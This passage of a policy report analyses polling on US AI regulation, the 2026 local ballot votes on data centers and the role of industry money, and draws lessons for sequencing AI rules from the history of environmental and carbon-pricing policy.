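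The Annenberg survey is a useful check on polls of volunteers because it uses a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random. It found that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% thought it had done too much. So the demand for regulation in volunteer polls probably isn't a result of who volunteers.

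The AI Policy Institute's polls may understate the difference between the parties. They found gaps of just a few points on most safety measures, while in the Annenberg survey 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. The different questions may explain this more than the different respondents do, since a Republican might support a particular testing bill and still not want to criticise President Trump's record.

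Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, which gives some idea of how settled their opinions are. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.55 on local data centers and 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country, where 1 would be a perfect match. These opinions are moderately stable, and part of the change on data centers was a real shift toward opposing them. Views on something as unfamiliar as a licensing board may well be less settled.

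A question can also make a measure look popular by leaving out its downsides. Quinnipiac mentioned one when it asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and found 86% in favor and 9% opposed. A 2025 Gallup poll in Public Citizen's collection used a similar condition and found 80% support for rules on safety and data security.

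But the 64% of Americans who already think AI is developing too fast would hardly mind slower development, and many would welcome it. A harder question would mention higher prices, fewer jobs in the respondent's state, worse versions of the tools they use at work, or Chinese companies taking the lead. The Chamber's poll did mention lost jobs and investment, and it found very low support, but its question was so one-sided that nobody can tell how much of the opposition came from those losses.

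### Where support falls

In the polls, support drops for both the weakest and the strongest measures. When offered both, people prefer binding rules to arrangements that rely on companies' good behaviour. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62% chose standards led by the government and 24% chose standards led by companies, and required review beat voluntary review by a similar margin. A transparency law is binding, but it lets each company write its own safety plan, so it might also do badly if voters could choose mandatory testing instead.

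A halt, one of the strongest measures, is popular mainly when the alternative is doing nothing. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. People seem to see the two as compatible until a pollster makes them choose, and then most choose regulation.

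A permanent ban is even less popular than a conditional halt. In the same poll, 40% thought companies should halt work on expert-level AI until they could show that it was safe and controllable, while 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. Campaigners who want a pause therefore have good reason to say what would end it. The Statement on Superintelligence does this. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll also included such a condition, but it still didn't get more support than standards did.

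Mandatory testing has the firmest support. Majorities in both parties favor it, people choose it over voluntary testing when they have to pick one, and it stays popular after people hear the arguments against it. Government approval before release looks nearly as popular, but pollsters have studied it less thoroughly. Advocates who want a popular measure can therefore push for more than disclosure.

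If Congress rejects a testing or licensing bill, the reason is more likely to be that few voters care enough to make legislators act than that the public disapproves. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

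## When public support turns into law

How closely politicians follow public opinion seems to depend largely on how much attention the public pays to the issue. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed studies of opinion and policy from major journals and literature reviews. He found that opinion influenced policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The influence was stronger on more salient issues, and it stayed strong when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites.

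That result may be too optimistic, because researchers tend to study issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters tend to ask about issues already in the news. Burstein instead drew a random sample of 60 policy proposals for *American public opinion, advocacy, and policy in Congress* (2014). The public could get what it wanted, but mainly on the few issues that attracted its attention. Organised interests weren't necessarily winning on the rest, since most issues drew very little political activity of any kind. Burstein suggests that politics may be "a struggle for attention" more than a battle between the public and organised interests.

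A small safety group might therefore do well on a question nobody else is working on, such as which federal agency should collect incident reports. It should expect companies to be involved in debates over testing or licensing, where they have a lot to lose.

More attention may not always help. *Democracy's Denominator* started from hundreds of issues on the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000 and compared public opinion on them with what the government did. It found little or no relationship overall, and a negative one on issues that drew heavy media coverage. Perhaps some proposals stay in the news for years because they are popular and Congress won't pass them. The research gives advocates better evidence that low salience hurts a popular bill than that high salience will pass it.

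### How often majorities get their way

Even on familiar issues, state laws often conflict with majority opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, gambling and health care. Few national surveys include enough people from states like Wyoming to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips pooled many surveys and estimated each state's opinion partly from the make-up of its population. They found that state law matched majority opinion about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance on a yes-or-no policy.

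States were still more likely to have a policy if more of their residents wanted it, and law matched opinion more often on salient issues. A follow-up with newer data, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found the same deficit, with some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

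Individual legislators' votes match majority opinion more often than the laws they produce do. Matsusaka (2025) found that state legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. But legislators vote only on bills that reach them, and a committee, the other chamber or the governor can block a popular bill. Congress has a similar record. According to The Context's *Issue representation*, it failed to represent majority opinion in roughly half of the policy areas it addressed between 2006 and 2022, often by blocking popular policies.

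Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) conducted the best-known study of whose opinions influence policy. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and added up the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income support predicted policy on its own, but it had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups.

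Critics think Gilens and Page's conclusion goes too far. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that their statistical test was prone to underestimating the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same questions and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of them. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page could answer that, with so much agreement, the middle class gets its way mostly by coincidence, because richer people want the same thing.

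This dispute matters less for AI policy than a simpler result in the same data. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. The support of 71% of voters therefore doesn't guarantee that the government will adopt mandatory testing, and if testing were an average issue, its chances would be worse than even.

### Why a popular bill can cost votes

In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 70% favour a testing bill and 15% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the bill, the legislator gains up to 2,100 votes by backing it. If 10% of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because they work in the industry, the legislator loses up to 4,500. The legislator therefore does better by voting no, even though supporters outnumber opponents by almost five to one.

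The bill becomes worth backing once more than about 2.1% of its supporters would switch. A campaign could reach that threshold by making existing supporters care more, without persuading anyone new.

Legislators don't know these percentages, and their advisers often misjudge even how many constituents approve of a policy. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate constituents' opinions on issues such as gun background checks and limits on carbon dioxide, then compared the answers with estimates from large surveys. Staff were often far off, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information gave more skewed estimates.

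That study was about which side voters take. Staff probably find it harder to judge how much voters care about an issue, since a poll can record approval in one question but measures of priority depend heavily on how the pollster asks. A safety group that brings a district poll to a congressional office may well tell the staff something new, but they will still want to know whether the issue would change anyone's vote.

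### Two theories of when to go public

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands made their rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Takeovers can lead to mass layoffs, yet voters rarely follow the rules that govern them. Political parties mostly left the subject alone, so organised managers shaped the rules. Their power came less from campaign donations than from their ability to lobby and from legislators who deferred to their expertise.

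Executive pay, by contrast, made voters angry. That gave politicians a reason to act against managers' wishes, and technical expertise counted for less. Someone who wants to regulate business should therefore draw public attention to the issue.

Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) gives more conditional advice. Outside lobbying means getting ordinary people to put pressure on officials through letters, calls or rallies. Kollman used polls, interviews with interest group leaders and a game theory model to explain when groups lobby this way. He starts from the premise that legislators can find out how popular a position is but are less sure how much people care about it. It is hard to get thousands of people to call about something they don't care about, so thousands of calls are evidence that people care. A group can also use a campaign to make more people care.

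Both uses work best for a group whose position is popular. If the position is unpopular, a public campaign may get a weak response or mobilize a majority that disagrees. A group with an unpopular position should usually stick to private meetings, though Culpepper would expect business to beat it there.

Neither book is about AI, but each has implications for the measures in this debate:

| Measure | If Culpepper is right | If Kollman is right |
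|---|---|---|
| Popular but weak, such as a transparency law | Companies can shape the details in private, so attention helps to protect the text | Go public, if people can be brought to care about disclosure |
| Popular and strong, such as mandatory testing | Attention is essential, because companies have more to lose | Go public, because the majority agrees |
| Strong but unpopular, such as a ban when voters could have standards instead | Companies win in private | A public campaign alerts a majority that prefers standards |

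Under each theory, publicity helps a popular but weak measure, but a campaign may not be worth funding. If the main companies already publish safety plans, they may accept a law that requires them to. A campaign would then use up money and goodwill on a bill that could pass without it. Publicity becomes more useful if the companies start rewriting the bill's definitions.

Open campaigning helps a popular, strong measure the most, because companies have good reason to fight such a measure in private and legislators who hear from the public will hear mostly from supporters. Advocates who follow either theory should therefore be more willing to campaign openly for mandatory testing than for an equally popular transparency law.

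Neither column has a good way to turn an unpopular strong measure into law. Its advocates could wait for an event that changes people's minds. Or they could follow Kollman's advice for popular positions until Congress has a standards bill to offer instead, since a ban polls well when the alternative is no regulation.

Neither theory establishes how long public attention has to last. A legislator may promise a bill while constituents are calling and lose interest a year later. Leicht expects attention to AI to be especially volatile.

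### How support falls during a campaign

Public attention also gives opponents a reason to spend money, which can reduce support for a popular idea. In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019), Anderson, Marinescu and Shor estimated that the campaigns over Washington State's two carbon tax ballot measures cut support by about 20 percentage points.

Unlike most poll questions, a ballot measure has a full text that opponents can search for whatever voters will like least. Opponents don't need to persuade voters that the goal is bad, because voters who are unsure whether the measure will work can vote no and leave things as they are. Supporters have the harder job of convincing voters that this text is better than waiting for another.

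A 20-point fall would take support for mandatory testing from 71% to 51%. Support probably wouldn't fall that far, because a testing rule has no obvious cost to households, whereas a carbon tax visibly raises energy prices. Support for testing also held up when the Program for Public Consultation presented both sides, but in a real campaign, an industry with more money than its opponents can publicize its arguments more widely.

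Most AI laws go through legislatures, where the public doesn't vote on the text. A campaign can still affect these laws because legislators have to anticipate the attack ads their votes would make possible. Advocates should test how well a bill would survive against the ad its opponents would run.

### How much AI matters to voters

Early in 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. By November, one poll showed that AI had hardly affected the midterms, while another showed that it had influenced most voters.

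When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what drove people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, according to its founder, Brent Buchanan (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several more results, and Reason reported one from before the election.

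| Poll | What it asked about | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | AI: 1%, last | Mills |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centers: 3% | Reason |
| TrueDot.ai, October | The most important issue in people's vote | Data centers: 3%, 14th of 15 | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% | Lundry |
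| NBC News exit poll | Whether AI and data centers were a factor | 23% crucial, 33% major | Lundry |
| CBS News exit poll | Whether data centers were a major factor | Over half | CBS News |

The low figures come from questions about what mattered most, and the high ones from questions that let people rate an issue without ranking it against others. Suppose 100 voters all put the cost of living first and AI second. AI would get 0% if a pollster asked for the single most important issue, but could get 100% if the pollster asked whether AI was a major factor, even if the voters answered both questions truthfully and didn't change their minds.

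People who rate issues one at a time can also call nearly everything important. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Only 56% said the same of AI and data centers.

Asking people about an issue also encourages them to say it influenced their vote. TrueDot tested this by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and may have preferred the lower number, but because TrueDot divided people at random, the 24-point gap is good evidence that wording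 affects the answers.

Both kinds of question have some merit. A legislator deciding whether a vote on AI could end their career should look at the low figures, because they come closer to measuring how many people would switch sides over it. If 3% of voters chose a candidate based on data centers alone, and four in five of them chose the same one, that candidate's lead would be 1.8 points larger than if they had split evenly, which can matter in a close race.

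The high figures show how many people a campaign might reach. Buchanan's own poll had a similar split. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. These voters would apparently approve of a crackdown, but few had voted to get one.

These polls are a poor guide to how much voters care about frontier safety. Most asked about data centers, and NBC's exit poll combined them with AI. A voter furious about an electricity bill and another afraid of losing control of AI could both have called the subject crucial.

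### The local votes of November 3

Opponents of data centers did far better in local votes than one might expect from the issue rankings. They won 40 of the 41 contests that Bonatesta (2026) counted for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures that limited development or expressed opposition to it, and defeated 13 that would have helped it or expressed support. The opponents' only loss was a proposed limit that voters rejected.

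| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas without them | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
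| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning land for industrial use | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
| Adding data centers to a site's permitted uses | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Defeated |
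| Upholding terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Review requirements for large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Lundry used a wider definition and counted 47 measures that day, of which opponents of data centers won 46. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, also reports that opponents won 46 of 47, but counts a different set of measures, the 41 November contests plus six from earlier in the year.

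Most results weren't close. In Lundry's count, the restrictive side's median winning share was about 77%. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots favored restrictions, and in Wilmington about 80% of voters voted to overturn rezonings their council had approved.

The strictest measures often won the most support. Blanket bans averaged 78% and votes against specific projects averaged 79%, while bans that applied only above a certain size or power demand averaged 71%. Procedural rules that didn't mention data centers averaged 51%, or 57% without Harwood. Grove City's voter approval rule passed with 55%, and a zoning measure in Sprigg Township, Ohio, passed with 53%.

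Voters in the national polls preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI, but the local ballots didn't offer that choice, so this apparent reversal may not reflect a real difference in opinion. Procedural rules may have won less support simply because voters couldn't tell what they were for. Only five procedural rules were on the ballot, in different places, so the averages can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the towns.

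If wording did matter, light measures on AI could have trouble winning public support. A bill requiring "written findings" or "third-party review" may be easier for companies to accept, but it gives voters little to picture. Still, a modest measure can be very popular when its purpose is obvious. Perry's rule, which won 87%, set a condition instead of a ban, requiring hyperscale data centers that wanted a tax break to put up money first.

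### Why Harwood voted the other way

Harwood's proposal would have required certain large projects to go through an independent technical review and at least one public hearing. The city would also have had to justify any approval in writing with substantial evidence. Voters rejected the proposal by 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). It wouldn't have affected Applied Digital's existing data center development in the city, and Mayor Blake Hankey objected to presenting the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

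The Harwood measure also faced organised opposition. The mayor opposed it, and the regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, a supporter, also blamed a rewritten ballot summary that made the measure sound more burdensome. He would probably have voted no himself if he had read only the summary.

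Elsewhere, companies sometimes had little reason to fight. The deal behind the Wilmington rezonings had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Governing reported that when Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban in June, the measure had no formal opposition and the developer had already withdrawn. Landslides like these don't show how a ban would do against a well-funded campaign.

The Harwood vote doesn't show this either, because the measure was both procedural and contested, and there was no earlier poll to compare with the result. Mandan, also in North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on whether to ban data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. The developer Stark Power already plans a project there. If the company campaigns hard against the ban, the vote will be a better test of how an explicit ban survives opposition.

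### From local bans to national rules

People voted against data centers for many reasons, most of which had little to do with frontier models. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey by University of Massachusetts researchers that asked respondents to explain their views in their own words. In that survey, 28% brought up environmental damage and 15% brought up quality of life.

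Opposition also weakens with distance. In a Stockton University poll, 65% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, but voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally. A town that rejects a data center can still use its services if the company builds it elsewhere, whereas a national moratorium would stop the company from building it anywhere in the country.

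The local votes are therefore weak evidence even for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, the federal proposal they most resemble, and weaker evidence for licensing. A licensing law would let a company with approved models build even where the town objected, while a local ban would let the company train any model in the next county.

Some of the anger was about AI more generally. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and apparently wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. In TrueDot's survey, more voters said they were affected by a sense that politicians weren't listening (28%) than by the data centers themselves (23%). A safety campaign could address these feelings, and a rule that gives the public a say over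 frontier AI might appeal to voters more than a technical standard would.

But Mamo also warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment. The votes took place only where somebody put a measure on the ballot, which is more likely in a town where people are already angry. To learn what those voters think about frontier rules, a pollster could ask them whether they would accept a data center if the government had to approve the models inside it. If most still said no, their objection would be to the data center itself.

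### Candidates and the industry's money

Some prominent opponents of data centers won higher office. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans ran on hard-line positions on data centers. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. People who opposed a data center in their own community voted for Brown, according to a CBS News exit poll (2026).

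That doesn't show that the data center issue decided those races. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose local data centers, so Brown would have done well among opponents even if nobody had voted on the issue. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party. Opposition was popular among them without being salient enough to change most of their votes.

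Reason also reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left less contrast between the parties. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message. Either explanation would mean the ads did no harm, but neither gives candidates much reason to expect that similar ads would win votes.

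Chow found that super PACs supporting AI also struggled to turn their money into victories. Leading the Future, the network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. It backed candidates from both parties.

The industry's poor results in November are consistent with earlier research. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, zero effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections, where most voters already know which party they support. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. The industry's money could therefore still work against a state ballot measure on frontier AI, and safety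 groups shouldn't count on their own election money to do much better in general elections.

If Culpepper is right, companies' influence never depended mainly on donations, and a committee drafting a testing law will still need their expertise. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, described the industry's message as a request for rules that "don't really do too much". A company could get such rules by supporting a popular testing bill in public while asking the committee to exempt models it uses only internally.

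## Whether weak environmental measures led to strong ones

In the worked example with two bills, the best order depended on how passing the weak bill would change the strong bill's chances. AI laws are too new to show what that effect is, but governments have been passing mild environmental laws since the 1950s, and some went on to pass strict ones. For climate change, the strict measure most economists favour is a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that people or companies emit. It is usually much less popular than a subsidy for solar panels or electric cars, so climate campaigners have faced a similar choice between popular and high-impact policies.

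### How subsidies could lead to a carbon price

Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) points out that early climate policy threatens powerful companies when no strong interest group supports it. A government that starts with a carbon price therefore faces opposition before it has supporters. A subsidy can create a group of supporters. A firm that makes wind turbines, for example, has workers, investors and lobbyists who all gain if a later law makes coal power more expensive.

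Jonas Meckling and colleagues made this argument in *Science* in 2015. According to CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?*, a University of California summary, they found that coalitions for clean energy grew stronger as green industries formed and expanded. Subsidies can also make a later carbon price less painful, because clean technology gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and a household that can afford an electric car has less reason to fear a tax on petrol.

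In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) describe four barriers that an early policy might lower: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose money, weak institutions, and the risk that polluters will move somewhere with laxer rules. They also say that anyone who claims a weak policy led to a strong one has to show that a barrier existed, that the weak policy helped lower it, and that the strong policy followed as a result.

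An early policy can also make things worse. Firms that depend on a subsidy will fight to keep it, even after a better policy becomes possible. Pahle and colleagues call this a "bad lock-in".

### Germany and California

In 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of renewable power a fixed long-term price and a connection to the grid. At the time, solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Lawmakers wanted to bring that cost down by giving manufacturers a protected market. They directed the money to new companies and investors because the big utilities were reluctant to change.

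Costs fell until renewable power was nearly competitive with fossil fuels, and Germany raised its targets. It originally aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewables by 2020. In the late 2000s it raised this to 30%, and in 2012 it added a target of at least 80% by 2050.

But the subsidies' success was expensive for customers, who paid for them through a surcharge on their bills. The surcharge rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, which raised the yearly charge for a household using 3.5 megawatt-hours from about €126 to €184. After public criticism, the government reformed the subsidy in 2014 and later used auctions to set its level. By 2016 it had also partly exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from the surcharge. Pahle and colleagues think the reforms and exemptions kept the policy in place.

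In 2021 Germany, which already subsidised renewable power, introduced a national carbon price of €25 a tonne on fuels for transport and heating. The order fits the theory, but the subsidies may not have caused the carbon price. German power stations had been subject to a European carbon price since 2005, when the renewable industry was much smaller, and politicians agreed on the national price in 2019, a year of large climate protests. There is better evidence that subsidies led to higher renewable targets, since cheaper solar and wind power made those targets easier to meet.

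California's early measures also built institutions. The state began tackling air pollution in the 1960s and promoting renewable energy in the 1970s and 1980s, so its regulators had long experience by the time it set limits on greenhouse gases in 2006. When opponents tried to suspend that law with a ballot measure in 2010, green businesses helped defend the law, and voters rejected the measure.

California's history offers some support for the "scaffolding" argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that laws against familiar harms can prepare the way for laws against catastrophic ones. Smog was a local problem that people could see and smell, and the agency that dealt with it later regulated greenhouse gases, a global problem. But the same may not happen with AI, because smog and greenhouse gases often come from the same engines and power stations, while a chatbot that harms teenagers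 and a model that can design a pathogen may need quite different tests.

### The order in other countries

Germany and California are favourable examples because both ended up with strict policies. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked more broadly at the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and voluntary agreements, and worked out which type countries tended to adopt first.

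Countries that adopted a national carbon price did so after almost every other type of policy. The move from other policies to a carbon price took 5 to 18 years on average. Countries with more policies already in place were more likely to adopt a carbon price in a given year and tended to set a higher one.

This is good evidence that mild policies usually come first but weaker evidence that they help bring about stronger ones. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies first to reduce the burden on those who will pay it, in which case the planned price caused the subsidies. The researchers had to leave out Finland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Poland because their policy records were incomplete. Those countries were among the first to tax carbon, so they are the obvious places to look for exceptions. At the end of 2020, about 150 countries still had no national carbon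 price.

In *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) examined whether the benefits of earlier policies win over voters as well as businesses. They surveyed Swiss voters just before a June 2021 referendum on a tougher climate law. People who thought existing benefits, such as support for electric vehicles, were effective were more willing to accept higher carbon prices. The link was strongest among conservatives and people who didn't consider climate change a pressing issue.

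The researchers varied the carbon prices at random but couldn't do the same with people's opinions of earlier policies. Someone who generally trusts the government may think its subsidies work and also accept its taxes. Swiss voters then narrowly rejected the real law, so any goodwill the earlier benefits had created was not enough to pass it.

### Experiments on crowding out

The opposite worry is that a mild measure makes people think the problem is under control. Seth Werfel tested this in Japan, where many people had cut their electricity use after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. His experiments, reported in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), had more than 14,000 participants.

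In the main experiment, half of about 12,000 people ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. They were about 13% less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax (Stanford, 2017). The effect was larger for people who had ticked more boxes, while a checklist with only one very easy step made no difference. Werfel concluded that people who felt they had done enough didn't want the government to make them do more.

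Six experiments that Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein published in 2019 are a closer match for AI than using less air conditioning, which isn't a law. The mild policy was a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and the strong one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

In the first experiment, 201 people decided whether to adopt the tax. When the tax was the only policy on offer, 70% chose it. When people could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. A larger repeat of the experiment found a drop from 72% to 63%, which could just about have been due to chance.

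To check whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once, the researchers offered some participants an unrelated nudge about retirement savings. Support for the tax stayed at 44%, whereas with the green nudge it fell from 45% to 26%. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% backed the tax if they considered it first, but only 59% did if they had already considered the green nudge. More than half of these graduates had held a job in which they influenced policy, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

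In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. This drop disappeared when the researchers explained either that the nudge would do little to cut emissions (72% support) or that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes (73%). Learning that the nudge was weak hardly changed support for the nudge.

That result should encourage anyone who wants both a transparency law and a licensing law. Advocates can tell people that published safety plans won't stop a dangerous model, and may lose little support for the transparency law. The danger is that politicians oversell it. A governor who signs a transparency law and announces that the state has made AI safe is encouraging the belief that reduces support for stronger measures.

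### How often crowding out happens

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed this research and found that crowding-out effects are often small. These effects are less likely when people see two actions as similar or as steps towards the same goal. Promoting plastic recycling to students, for example, reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund, which has little obvious connection to recycling. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found the effect in agriculture too, when people were first asked to think about cheap ways of reducing emissions.

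The reason people hear for a first step also matters. In some studies in Raimi's review, encouraging people to save energy for the sake of the environment could increase their support for climate policy. Appeals to save money either failed to increase it or reduced it. AI campaigns that use popular frames risk the same result. For example, a data center law promoted only through concern about electricity bills may leave voters no more interested in frontier models, and perhaps less.

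Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) challenged Werfel's result more directly in *Moderating spillover*. They recruited 3,373 Americans and asked some to tick off their green habits from a list of 13. Some of these also wrote about how the habits related to their values. Everyone then considered a carbon tax of $50 a ton, described in one version as costing the average consumer about $60 a month and in the other as paid by polluting industries.

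Thinking about green habits reduced support for the tax only when individuals would bear the cost and people hadn't connected the habits to their values. When people did make that connection, support rose.

The costs of frontier AI rules would fall mainly on a few large companies, so voters have less reason to feel they have already done their share. Crowding out among the public may therefore be less of a problem for AI than for carbon taxes.

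Legislators may respond differently. A committee has limited time, and a chair who has just spent a year on a transparency bill may not want to take up licensing. Companies can then ask Congress to wait to see how the new law works. None of these experiments tested whether this happens, although the policy graduates' answers suggest that people who know how policy works also let a mild measure displace a strong one.

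### A strong law passed at the right moment

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 seems to support starting with a strong measure. About 20 million Americans had taken part in the first Earth Day that April. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival at the next election, competed to look tougher on pollution, and the Senate passed its bill 73 to 0. The final law required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, though they did not yet know how.

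Regulators and Congress later postponed the deadlines, but carmakers were fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars by 1975. A standard that nobody could yet meet had forced them to develop the technology. Licensing could similarly force AI developers to learn how to show that a model is safe. But carmakers kept selling cars during the extensions. If regulators kept granting AI developers extensions, the companies could release the models that worried Congress.

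The 1970 law also had weaker predecessors. Congress had funded research on air pollution from 1955, and a 1967 law left most of the work to the states. Those laws gave officials experience, and their poor results gave Muskie a reason to ask for more. So the Clean Air Act shows that a weak law needn't prevent a strong one if the public is alarmed and politicians are competing for the credit, but it doesn't show that campaigners should skip weak laws.

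### A bargain without a movement

By 2009 many environmental groups hoped to reach a deal with industry instead. Several had joined large companies in a coalition that helped shape a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. To win support, the bill's sponsors offered many of the permits for free. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, but it died in the Senate in 2010.

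The Harvard scholar Theda Skocpol argued in a 2013 report that the groups had put too much faith in insider bargaining. They won over some companies but had no organised supporters across the country to pressure senators, while conservative activists were turning Republicans against climate policy. Health reform passed the same Congress, helped by a much stronger grassroots network. Legal Planet's *On Carbon Pricing and Mass Climate Movements* (2024) describes a strategy inspired by Skocpol's work, in which advocates design a policy to help build a mass movement.

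Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, puts more weight on the bill's cost. Senators in both parties worried that it would raise their constituents' energy prices. The two explanations are compatible, since an expensive bill needs more organised support, but they lead to different advice for AI. If Skocpol is right, Leicht's plan to reach a compromise with companies could fail in the same way, because a company's support doesn't secure a senator's vote. If the main problem was energy prices, AI rules may be easier to pass.

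Washington State's carbon votes show how hard it is to fix such a bill by changing its terms. In 2016 voters considered a carbon tax that would have returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax, which was meant to appeal to conservatives. Some environmental and social justice groups objected because the measure didn't invest in clean energy or in the communities that pollution had harmed most, and it got 41% of the vote. The 2018 measure would have spent the money on both. It united much of the left, but oil companies spent about $30 million against it, and it got 43%.

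Two quite different designs therefore won almost the same share of the vote. In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a cap-and-trade law without a public vote. Opponents put its repeal on the ballot in 2024, and 62% voted to keep the law. Voters may have come to like the projects it paid for, and its defenders had far more money than the repeal campaign. But unsure voters also tend to vote no, which helped block the ballot proposals in 2016 and 2018 and helped keep the law in 2024.

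### Whether strict laws become popular

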